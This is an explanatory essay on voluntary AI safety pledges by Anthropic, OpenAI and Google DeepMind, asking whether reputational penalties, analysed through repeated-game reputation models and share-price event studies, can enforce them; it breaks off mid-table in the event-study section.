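# How Long Reputational Penalties Last and Whether They Can Enforce Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

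## What AI companies have pledged and what a reputational penalty is

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about how they will test those models and when they will hold them back. A pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct and that no law requires it to keep. Governments and companies usually call this a "voluntary commitment." Laws now back parts of some pledges, but for the most part no court or regulator can act when a company falls short. The company instead risks that other people will trust it less.

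Whether that risk is enough to hold a company to its word depends a good deal on what it promised in the first place.

### Three layers of pledge

The Biden administration announced the earliest of these pledges on 21 July 2023, from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and more companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. The sixth, probably the easiest to check, commits companies to publish a report on each significant new model they release, covering the safety tests they ran, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Other items are so loose that it is hard to picture a company breaking them. For example, the eighth commits companies to support research on AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which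 most of them would do anyway.

Where the September text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the company's own best existing model. The July version, as quoted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), covered only models ahead of the whole industry, so the later wording also applies to companies that trail their rivals. Ee and O'Brien also point out that the companies promised to test their models but never explained how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could publish alarming test results, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

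On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates as well as American firms, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out how the company would test its most capable models, what it would do when they became dangerous, and the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

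The Seoul text is a firm promise, but each company sets the thresholds that determine what the promise requires, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The signatories can also change their approach, as long as they explain the change in public.

The last layer of pledges is the companies' own frameworks, where they fill in the details. Three matter most here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit.

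The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain promises specific enough to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead regardless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model is "High" if, for example, it could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.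 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small group of trusted testers.

### What "voluntary" means

Nobody forces a company to sign a voluntary pledge. In practice, the company also writes the rule, decides whether it has kept the rule, and can change the wording.

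OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each make their own safety judgments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for misuse risks it may take into account what other companies' public models can already do. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), concluded that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

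A company assessing its own models can reach conclusions that go against its interests. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to build stronger safeguards. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, though the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. It also promises outside review of a Risk Report, but this is automatic only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge it.

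Companies can also change the wording of their pledges. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that, in the first year, it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but anybody who wanted to hold the company to three months no longer had a rule to cite.

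Other rewrites made larger changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company split the policy into steps it would take whatever its rivals did and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. OpenAI had loosened its own rules in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

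*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a pledge in February 2026. The company can reply that it always planned the policy as a living document. A broken pledge is one that a company misses, ignores or withdraws before it falls due. By that definition, an edit can break a pledge even if the company reserved the right to make edits. This seems more useful than exempting permitted edits if the question is about trust, because people who relied on the promise were relying on its main sentence, and few of them will be reassured by a revision clause they overlooked.

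### Why a company would pledge at all

Companies make these pledges partly because a promise they can rewrite is fairly easy to make, and partly because they expect to get something in return.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argues that companies should announce good practices as well as adopt them, because an announcement earns a company credit, makes it more likely to follow through and may prompt other companies to do the same.

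Companies that make pledges also get some influence over the law. The White House text describes its commitments as "designed to advance" a legal regime for AI, and the companies meant them to last only until regulation covered the same ground. The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, welcoming them as a foundation for domestic regulation. If a company has already written a rule, the eventual law has a decent chance of resembling it. Ee and O'Brien (2023) left open the possibility that pledges might instead block regulation, since a government that already has a promise may feel less need for a statute. A company could make the same pledge with either outcome in mind.

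Recruitment is a harder motive to document, and Anthropic does not list it among its reasons. Still, some of the people able to build these models worry about what the models might do, and a company with a published safety policy is an easier place for them to work.

Announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) gave an internal motive first. It wanted a "forcing function" that would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. If so, companies keep some pledges without any outside penalty, and reputational penalties are needed only where internal discipline fails.

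Anthropic also hoped its rivals would follow, in what it calls a "race to the top", and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI did so three months after Anthropic and Google DeepMind eight months after, which is consistent with Anthropic's influence but doesn't prove it. For Google DeepMind, the approaching Seoul summit seems at least as good an explanation.

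Competition can also give companies a reason to weaken their pledges. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive, explaining the February 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". To address this problem, a company can make a conditional pledge, as AI Lab Watch had recommended, promising to do something burdensome if the others do it too. Anthropic's current policy includes a version of this. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

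### The penalty and who can impose it

A reputational penalty is what a company loses because others trust it less. It includes lost sales, employees who leave, candidates who never apply, more expensive financing and lost political goodwill. It excludes fines and damages, which a company has to pay even if nobody trusts it less.

An audience is any group whose trust matters to the company. Audiences differ in what they can withhold and how much they can see.

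| Audience | What it can withhold | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Subscriptions and contracts | The product, published reports, the news |
| Staff | Their labour, by leaving or by turning down an offer | Far more than outsiders; Anthropic promises to show full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees |
| Investors | Money, or money on good terms | What the company discloses, the news |
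| Governments | Contracts, a say in drafting rules, patience about regulation | Sometimes more than the public; the Seoul signatories agreed to share some details privately |
| The press | The benefit of the doubt | Public documents and whatever insiders pass on |

The press has little to withhold from companies, and it influences them mostly by informing others. Staff know a great deal, but they depend on the company for their pay and, in many cases, shares.

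Customers have the most money to withhold but, for this kind of pledge, perhaps the least reason to withhold it. OpenAI's framework deals with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the victims would suffer third-party harm, which is harm to people who do not trade with the company and so cannot punish it by leaving. Satisfied customers would have to leave on their behalf, usually before any harm had occurred.

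### Four things to find out

Whether the threat of a penalty can deter a company depends on how likely anyone is to notice the broken pledge, how large the penalty is at the start, how long it lasts, and what the company gains by breaking the pledge.

The usual way to measure how long something fades is its half-life, which for a penalty is the time it takes to fall to half its starting size. Suppose the company loses money at a rate of *L* a year at first, and that the loss then shrinks smoothly with a half-life of *h* years. Over the first half-life the company loses about 0.72 × *L* × *h*. Over the next it loses half of that, then half again, and the whole series adds up to about 1.44 × *L* × *h*. Multiply by the chance *p* that anyone notices, and the threat deters only if the result is bigger than the gain *G*:

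*p* × 1.44 × *L* × *h* > *G*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a broken pledge initially costs a company $500 million a year, this annual loss halves every six months, and there is a 50% chance that anyone notices. The expected penalty is then about $180 million, so breaking the pledge is profitable if the company gains more than that. If the annual loss halves every five years instead, the expected penalty is $1.8 billion. The duration of the losses matters as much as their initial size, though only the first losses are visible when a scandal is fresh.

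The formula is simplified, and real penalties may not shrink smoothly. They can disappear when news coverage ends, or return when a second scandal reminds people of the first. The formula also leaves out that the gain tends to come early and the penalty late.

*p* depends on whether a breach can be identified as well as on whether somebody is looking for one. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but nobody could say with confidence whether they had crossed it. If the company's own testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders will struggle to show that the company ignored one.

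At least one reported figure indicates what a company could gain by breaking a safety pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. A company that promised similar monitoring and quietly dropped it would save that money immediately. Safeguards may well become more expensive. Anthropic judged the cost of its current safeguards reasonable but warned that the stricter safeguards it once planned might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

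## What game theory says about audiences that forget

The condition *p* × 1.44 × *L* × *h* > *G* gives a dollar that a company loses in ten years the same weight as a dollar it loses tomorrow. It also assumes that customers, staff or governments will punish a company that lets them down, and will keep doing so. Game theorists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly with one simple example in which a seller can cut corners and a series of buyers must decide whether to trust it.

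### The product choice game

In the product choice game, a seller meets a new buyer in every period. The buyer decides whether to trust the seller, for example by placing a large order, and the seller decides whether to make a good product or a cheap one. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) uses the payoffs below, with the seller's first in each pair.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
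|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −*c*, *x* |
| Low effort | 1 + *c*, −*x* | 0, 0 |

High effort costs the seller *c*, so the seller gains *c* by cheating a buyer who trusts it. A number *x* between 0 and 1 measures how cautious the buyer is. If she puts the chance of high effort at *q*, she earns *q* − *x*(1 − *q*) on average by trusting and *xq* by not trusting, so she trusts when *q* is greater than *x*.

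If the buyer and seller meet only once, the seller does better with low effort whatever the buyer does. The buyer knows this and withholds her trust, so both get 0 instead of 1. For an AI company, high effort would mean keeping a safety pledge, and *c* would be the saving from breaking it.

Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely and buyers hear about what happened to earlier buyers. If the seller cheats, nobody trusts it for the next *T* periods, and then everybody forgives it. Cheating earns the seller an extra *c* today, after which it gets 0 instead of 1 in each of those *T* periods. How much that hurts depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the seller values next period's payoff relative to this period's. A loss of 1 next period is worth *d* today, a loss of 1 the period after that is worth *d*², and so on. The threat deters cheating if

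*c* ≤ *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ

With *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 for one period of lost trust, 2.44 for three periods and 9 if trust never returns. A seller that could gain 2 by cheating would cheat if buyers forgot after one period, but not if they remembered for three. A seller that could gain 10 would cheat even if buyers never forgot.

How long buyers remember matters less to an impatient seller. With *d* = 0.5, losing trust for one period lowers the seller's payoff by 0.5, and a permanent loss lowers it by only 1. The permanent loss is therefore twice as bad as the one-period loss, compared with ten times as bad for the patient seller.

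When this condition holds, trust can survive, but it may not. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out that a patient seller can end up with any payoff between the one it gets without trust and the one it gets with full trust, depending on what everybody expects. They also note that in this version of the game, however often the seller has worked hard, the game that remains is identical to the one it started with. Buyers therefore have no reason to think better of the seller, and its "reputation" is just a label for what they happen to expect.

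### A penalty that fades

Audiences seldom all forgive on the same day, so go back to the loss that starts at *L* a year and halves every *h* years. After *t* years it is running at *L* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), or equivalently *L* × e^(−(ln 2/*h*)*t*). If the company discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year, it multiplies the loss at time *t* by a further e^(−*rt*). The sum over all future years is then

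*L* / (ln 2/*h* + *r*)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With *r* = 0 this is the familiar 1.44 × *L* × *h*. The condition for deterrence becomes

*p* × *L* / (ln 2/*h* + *r*) > *G*

The table uses invented, round-number rates to make the formula's arithmetic easier to follow, although researchers have measured how fast real penalties fade in share prices, sales and votes. The second column is for a company that discounts at 10% a year. The third is for a company that also sees roughly a 30% chance each year that the contest will end and its reputation will stop mattering, which has the same effect as raising *r* to 40%.

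| Half-life of the loss | Total penalty, *r* = 10% | Total penalty, *r* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.23*L* | 0.22*L* |
| One year | 1.26*L* | 0.91*L* |
| Five years | 4.2*L* | 1.9*L* |
| Never fades | 10*L* | 2.5*L* |

Discounting shrinks a long penalty much more than one that fades within months. In the earlier $500 million example, a 10% discount rate cuts the six-month penalty from $180 million to about $170 million and the five-year penalty from $1.8 billion to about $1.05 billion.

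Secrecy can also offset a long memory. If an audience notices only one broken pledge in twenty, a penalty with a five-year half-life is worth 0.21*L* in expectation, slightly less than a penalty with a two-month half-life that follows every broken pledge.

### How a clean record earns trust

Both conditions start from an audience that trusts the company. Economists explain that trust by assuming buyers are slightly unsure what type of seller they face. The seller may be an ordinary one that cheats when cheating is profitable, or a commitment type that always keeps its word. The seller's reputation is the probability that buyers assign to its being a commitment type.

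Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a patient seller whose whole record is visible to buyers. They proved that if buyers initially see even a very small probability that the seller will always exert high effort, its payoff must come close to what it would earn if it could commit to high effort permanently.

The argument counts the periods in which buyers withhold trust. Suppose buyers think there is a 1% chance that the seller is a commitment type, and *x* is 0.5, so they trust only if high effort is more likely than not. An ordinary seller imitates the commitment type by working hard every period. A buyer who withholds trust must think the chance of high effort is at most 50%, so when high effort happens, the probability that the seller is a commitment type at least doubles. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%,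 and from then on buyers trust the seller. The seller therefore works hard without being trusted in at most six periods.

Whether that investment is worthwhile depends on the seller's patience. In this worst case, with *d* = 0.9, the six wasted periods cost the seller 4.7*c* in present value and the trust that follows is worth 5.3, so imitation is worthwhile if *c* is below about 1.1. With *d* = 0.99, it is worthwhile if *c* is below about 16.

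### Why reputations wear out

In Levine and Fudenberg's model, buyers see everything the seller has done. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson assumed that buyers see only a noisy sign of the seller's effort, and found that an ordinary seller can't keep imitating a committed one forever.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that high effort produces a good sign nine times out of ten and low effort six times out of ten, and that buyers are 99% sure they face a commitment type. Even if they think an ordinary seller would always choose low effort, one bad sign lowers their confidence only to about 96%, because they put it down mostly to bad luck. A seller with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing from a single lapse, so it lapses occasionally. Over time these lapses produce more bad signs than luck can explain, and buyers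 eventually work out what kind of seller it is.

Assuming that the ordinary seller always works hard does not get around this. If buyers were certain that even an ordinary seller was working hard, they would blame every bad sign on luck, and the seller would have no reason to work hard.

This fits with the 1989 result because the two results concern different stretches of time. A patient seller's payoff, counted from the beginning, can still be high because the seller may enjoy many good years before buyers find it out. When buyers see effort perfectly, one lapse exposes the seller at once, and the fear of exposure can sustain a reputation indefinitely. When buyers see only noisy signs of effort, Cripps and colleagues think a lasting reputation needs some source of fresh doubt about the seller, such as the possibility that its type changes over time.

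Forgetting can have a similar effect. *Learning under Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2009) showed that, for one class of games, the wearing-out result depends on the audience having unlimited memory. If the signs are noisy enough, an audience with limited memory may never learn anything. The reputation then survives because nobody can tell whether the seller deserves it, which does little to help anyone who wants to constrain the seller.

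### Records that expire

Some records cover only a fixed period, like a credit file that drops old defaults. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market where each new buyer sees only the last few periods of the seller's conduct.

When a seller has cheated recently, the next buyer sees this and knows that the seller is not a commitment type. She may still trust it a little, because it is working towards a clean record and won't cheat for a small gain and have to start over. As the lapse ages, later buyers trust the seller more. Eventually the lapse drops off the record, and new buyers can no longer tell the seller from a commitment type. Trust is then at its highest, so cheating is most profitable. The seller cheats and the cycle begins again. Liu and Skrzypacz call the build-up of trust a "reputation bubble" because it benefits the buyers who know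 about the lapse at the expense of later buyers who know less.

In that market, a lapse at least hurts the seller for a while. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) found in *Community Enforcement of Trust* that a lapse may bring no penalty at all. In the loan market they mostly discuss, a lender who sees a borrower's last *K* transactions wants to exclude defaulters for *K* periods, but each lender cares only about whether its own loan will be repaid.

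A borrower whose default is about to drop off her record has as much to lose from another default as someone with a clean file, so she is a good risk, and a lender who can see this will lend to her. That shortens the exclusion by one period. The borrower who is two periods from a clean file is then in the same position, and a lender will lend to her too. The reasoning repeats until no exclusion is left, and once default is no longer penalized, nobody lends to anyone.

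Their solution is to give lenders less information, showing only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last *K* periods. Lenders then can't tell borrowers whose exclusion is nearly over from those who defaulted last month, who are bad risks because they face a long exclusion whatever they do. If *K* is large enough, the average borrower with a default on file is too risky, so lenders refuse them all. The exclusion may have to last longer than is needed to deter borrowers from defaulting, because it must also deter lenders from lending to past defaulters.

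A similar effect could shorten a reputational penalty on an AI company. A customer who expects a recently shamed company to behave especially well has a good reason to buy from it now. If enough customers think this way, the company loses little business and has little reason to behave well.

Old misconduct can also become less informative because the seller has changed. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers who switch between good and bad at random, for example when the management changes. After a bad mark, buyers' estimate of the seller drifts back towards the market average even though they have forgotten nothing, and the gap shrinks with a half-life of ln 2 divided by the rate of change. If sellers have an overhaul every five years on average, the half-life is about three and a half years.

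Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo showed that permanent records can destroy a market in which the average seller is not worth buying from. After a bad mark, a seller's expected quality climbs back towards the average but never above it, so nobody buys from that seller again. Every good seller turns bad sooner or later, so in the long run the market shuts out almost all of them. To prevent this, a record-keeper should keep bad marks for a long but limited time and delete good ones quickly. Long-lasting good marks would separate proven sellers from the rest, leaving a worse pool of unmarked sellers that buyers would not try. Elul and Gottardi had earlier recommended roughly the reverse for credit files, which was to forget defaults and keep repayments for ever. The recommendations differ largely because the records serve different purposes. Elul and Gottardi were interested in borrowers' effort. Kovbasyuk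 and Spagnolo used a basic model in which sellers don't choose their quality, although they report that their results hold qualitatively when effort matters.

Benjamin Sperisen's dissertation, *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, contains the closest match to a penalty with a half-life. In its model, buyers sample past periods at random and are less likely to see older ones. If memory fades faster than a "fairly lax threshold", the seller always does whatever is most profitable today. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the next buyer has a 50% chance of learning about a lapse, the one after that 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. These chances add up to 1, so the seller loses at most one buyer's worth of trust, however patient it is, and will cheat if it gains more than that by doing so.

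*Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) also studies a market in which reputation harms everybody because an honest mechanic is tempted to do the wrong repair just to look honest. In that market, a short memory avoids the harm only by making reputation useless, because customers never learn enough to change their minds.

### When one period of memory is enough

For an important class of games, *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the earlier results, in which short memories looked bad for enforcement. Each buyer sees how many times the seller put in high and low effort during the last *K* periods, but not the order or how long the seller has been in business. Even if *K* is 1, a patient seller that always works hard can get close to the payoff of a seller that always keeps its word.

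This depends on the assumption that high effort costs the seller less when buyers trust the seller. Pei's example is a seller of customised goods. If the buyer doubts the seller and returns part of the order, the seller has to sell those goods on the open market, where customised goods fetch less than standard ones. High effort therefore costs the seller more when the buyer is distrustful.

To repair a damaged name, a seller must work hard while buyers distrust it, and effort costs more then than when buyers trust it. If that is worthwhile, so is working hard while buyers trust it, and the seller would never have damaged its name. A sensible seller will therefore never exploit a good name and later rebuild it, which Pei calls the "no-back-loop" property.

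So a seller exploits a clean record at most once in its life. A buyer who sees a clean record, even one covering a single period, knows the seller might be about to exploit it. But she doesn't know the date, and this happens at most once in a very long time, so she puts the risk close to zero and trusts the seller. That makes a clean record valuable, and a seller can always get one by working hard.

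A longer memory then lets more buyers find out about each lapse and punish it, but it also gives each of them less reason to do so.

Suppose buyers remember 20 periods and expect the seller to cheat once in every 20. A buyer who sees one lapse in the record knows that the seller is not a commitment type, but she puts the chance of its cheating her today at about one in twenty. With *x* = 0.9, she refuses to trust only if that chance is above 10%, so she buys. The seller can therefore cheat once every 20 periods without losing buyers, which is what they expected it to do. If buyers remember only five periods, one lapse suggests a risk of one in five, which is above the 10% limit, so the buyer refuses and the cycle cannot continue.

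Pei proved that buyers are sure to get close to their best possible payoff only if *K*, the length of the record they see, is below some cutoff. Above it, there are equilibria in which the seller cheats periodically and buyers keep buying, because a single broken promise in, say, a twenty-year record looks like an exception.

The one-period result assumes that trust makes good conduct cheaper, which may not be true of AI safety. Filters that screen users' requests cost more as a company gains users, so trust increases the temptation to cut them. That looks more like Liu and Skrzypacz's market, where sellers build up trust and then exploit it. Monitoring a training run costs the same whether or not the public trusts the company, although a distrusted company may find it harder to afford. On balance, such cycles seem the better guess for AI companies, though the answer could differ between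 safeguards.

### Records that the seller can erase

Buyers in these models may forget what the seller did, but the seller can't erase its own record. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* lets the seller pay at the end of each period to delete what it has just done, as an online shop might offer a gift card to a customer who takes down a bad review. The seller can't invent good conduct. Buyers see whatever is left, without knowing how much the seller has deleted or how long it has been in business. The seller may be a commitment type, which always works hard and never deletes anything.

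If deleting a lapse costs more than the *c* that the seller gains by cheating, the seller never deletes one, and a patient seller does well, as in the 1989 result. If deleting costs less than *c*, a seller that expects to be in business for long enough gets a payoff close to 0, the same as if nobody had ever trusted it, even if buyers think it is very probably a commitment type.

A seller that can cheat and erase the evidence can always keep its current standing. It will work hard only if one more good mark improves its position enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, so its rewards must rise steeply with each mark. Because buyers can reward it only so much, those rewards must reach their maximum after a fairly short record.

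Buyers, however, have reason to distrust a short clean record, because it could belong to a young commitment type or to an old cheat that has deleted most of its history. The longer sellers stay in business, the more old cheats there are among the short records, and the longer a record has to be to convince buyers. Once sellers stay in business long enough, buyers require a longer record than an ordinary seller is willing to build. In equilibrium, some ordinary sellers then reveal that they are ordinary at the start, which earns them nothing. This is a reasonable choice only if imitating a commitment type also earns next to nothing.

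In the standard models, it doesn't matter whether a seller values the future because it is patient or because it expects to survive. In Pei's model, however, a longer expected life makes the seller worse off. In an earlier draft, Pei let the commitment type adopt any rule for disclosing its history. No rule could raise the ordinary seller's payoff above what it would get if buyers had no information.

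Pei suggests interpreting the model as one in which a seller promises always to work hard and never to delete anything from its record. If buyers have even a small doubt that the seller will keep this promise, it is worth very little to the seller. Buyers do almost as well as they would if they knew the seller's type, so most of the damage from erasable records falls on sellers, including those that would have been willing to behave. This gives a company a selfish reason to want a record that it can't alter.

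### How well the models fit AI companies

In all of these models, the buyer distrusts a seller who has cheated because she expects a bad product. Most of the danger from a broken safety pledge falls on third parties, not on the chatbot's customer. In the product choice game, this means she is happy to buy at any *q* and won't leave, however long she remembers the broken pledge.

Defenders of reputation could answer that other audiences have a direct stake. Engineers may not want to help cause a disaster, and a government has citizens to protect. Customers might also infer from a broken safety pledge that the company's other promises, such as those about their data, are unreliable. To draw that inference, they must be judging the company's character, as the models with commitment types assume. They won't draw it if they think a company can be careless about one kind of promise and scrupulous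 about another.

Outsiders also see little of the relevant conduct. They see that a company released a model, but not whether it ran every test it promised or took the results seriously. Levine and Fudenberg warned that their result needs adjusting when different strategies look the same from outside. A careful company and a careless one will look the same in any year without an accident. If outsiders get noisy evidence of a company's conduct, the wearing-out result suggests that a company with a good reputation can occasionally cut corners with little harm to that reputation.

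However, Cripps and colleagues assumed that any sign could follow any conduct, so bad luck is always a possible excuse. Some evidence about AI companies doesn't fit that assumption. An internal message in which staff agree to skip a promised test could hardly exist at a company that ran the test. If such a message leaks, the company can't blame chance, and the situation is closer to perfect monitoring, where one lapse is enough to destroy a reputation. The company then has to consider how likely a leak is, which brings back *p*. A leak may also take years, and at a 10% discount rate, a two-year delay takes another 18% off the present value of the penalty.

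The edits that AI companies make to their pledges only loosely resemble Pei's erasable record, because his result requires buyers who can't tell that anything is missing. Anthropic publishes a history of changes to its policy, and anyone can compare an old version of a company's framework with the new one. People also know roughly how old these companies are, so an old company can't pass itself off as a young one with a short record.

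Editing a pledge does a different kind of damage. If a company relaxes a rule before it would have broken it, there may be no lapse to record, unless the audience counts the edit itself as a broken pledge. In Pei's sense, a company can erase the conduct behind the text, such as a worrying test result that it never writes up. A promise to publish on a schedule gives some protection against this. If a company has promised a risk report every six months and none appears, everybody can see the gap and draw their own conclusions.

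The models also assume a long series of similar choices, while an AI company makes a few very large ones. Six periods of disbelief does little harm to a shop with daily customers, but if each period is a new generation of AI models, six could be most of a company's life. Large choices also mean a large *c*, and with *d* = 0.9 no penalty can deter a seller whose gain is worth more than nine periods of trust.

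Audiences can learn faster if they watch smaller promises. Six risk reports published every three to six months take one and a half to three years. Large decisions are harder to hide than small ones, because a company has to release a model publicly to make money from it. But an opportunist would keep the small promises too, because they cost little and build the trust that makes one big betrayal profitable. A perfect record of publishing reports is therefore rather weak evidence about whether a company would hold back a model worth billions of dollars.

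### A race with an end

Some people at AI companies expect that within a few years, one company will have a permanent lead or AI will have changed the economy beyond recognition. If they are right, reputation would have to enforce safety pledges in a finite game.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the resulting puzzle the Chainstore Paradox. In the last period, the seller has no future trust to protect, so it cheats, and the buyers expect this. Because they won't trust it in the last period whatever it did before, it has nothing to protect in the second-to-last period either, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so trust never starts, even if the penalty has a five-year half-life or the buyers have perfect memory.

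Few people find this believable as a description of long games. As Mailath and Samuelson explain, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing a commitment type, a player with a fixed cooperative strategy, is enough to support cooperation in a game with a known end. An ordinary seller then has a reason to imitate the commitment type while there are still many periods left in which to benefit.

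That rescue weakens as the end approaches, because sellers have less to gain from future trust and an ordinary seller eventually stops pretending. If AI development has a decisive point, the models that companies build just before it will be the most capable and probably the most dangerous. Reputation could hold companies to their pledges on today's models but fail to do so for those later models.

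Nobody knows when the contest will end, or whether it will, so there is no known last period from which the argument can work backwards. An unknown end instead acts like a higher discount rate, as in the table's third column. A company that sees roughly a 30% chance each year of the contest ending would value a five-year penalty at 1.9*L* instead of 4.2*L*, and a permanent penalty at 2.5*L* instead of 10*L*. It would still care about the first months of a scandal almost as much as any other company would. An audience would therefore influence such a company more by making the initial loss larger, or by noticing more broken pledges, than by remembering them for longer.

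A company might also expect trust to matter after the decisive point. If governments then choose which companies may operate the most powerful systems, a record of broken pledges could hurt a company more in that one decision than through all the earlier years of lost sales. A company that expects to be too powerful to need anyone's permission would not expect trust to matter then, so how far reputation restrains the leaders of a race depends partly on whether they think they will need others' trust after winning.

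## What share prices show after corporate misconduct

Game theory can show how large a penalty must be to deter a company, but not how large real penalties are. Researchers have often estimated real penalties from share prices, because a share is a claim on a company's future profits. If investors expect a company to lose customers over the next ten years because of a scandal, they will pay less for its shares today.

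### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price. The researcher finds the day the public learned the news, which may be years before any fine, and estimates what the share's return would have been without the news. The simplest estimate is the whole stock market's return that day. The actual return minus the estimated return is the "abnormal return". If a share falls 7% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −5%. If the company was worth $40 billion the evening before, the news cost its shareholders about $2 billion.

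A share can move 5% for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over dozens or hundreds of companies that had similar news on different dates, which cancels out most of the unrelated movement. If the news arrives in stages, such as an admission followed by an investigation and a lawsuit, researchers add up the abnormal returns on those days.

This total contains more than lost trust. Investors also expect fines and lawsuits, and if the company lied about its finances, they have just learned that it was never worth what they paid. Researchers subtract these items and treat the remainder as the reputational part:

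reputational loss = total loss in value − fines − lawsuit settlements − correction of false accounts

The last item is the least obvious. Suppose a company owns assets worth $100 and investors value companies in its industry at 1.5 times their assets, so its shares are worth $150. If its managers report assets of $110, the shares rise to $165, then drop back to $150 when investors learn the true figure. Shareholders would lose that $15 even if every customer and lender still trusted the company.

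### Large penalties for false accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to all 585 companies that US federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

On the day of the first sign of trouble, such as an auditor's departure or a correction to past accounts, shares fell by an average of 25% relative to the market. For the 384 companies with enough data to break down the loss, abnormal returns summed over all announcement days averaged −38%, and losses totalled $152.5 billion.

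| Part of the loss | Share of the total | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 3.3% | What the companies had to pay in the end |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 5.5% | The eventual settlements |
| Correction of false accounts | 24.5% | Each company's largest yearly write-off, times its industry's usual ratio of market value to assets |
| Reputation | 66.6% | Whatever remained |

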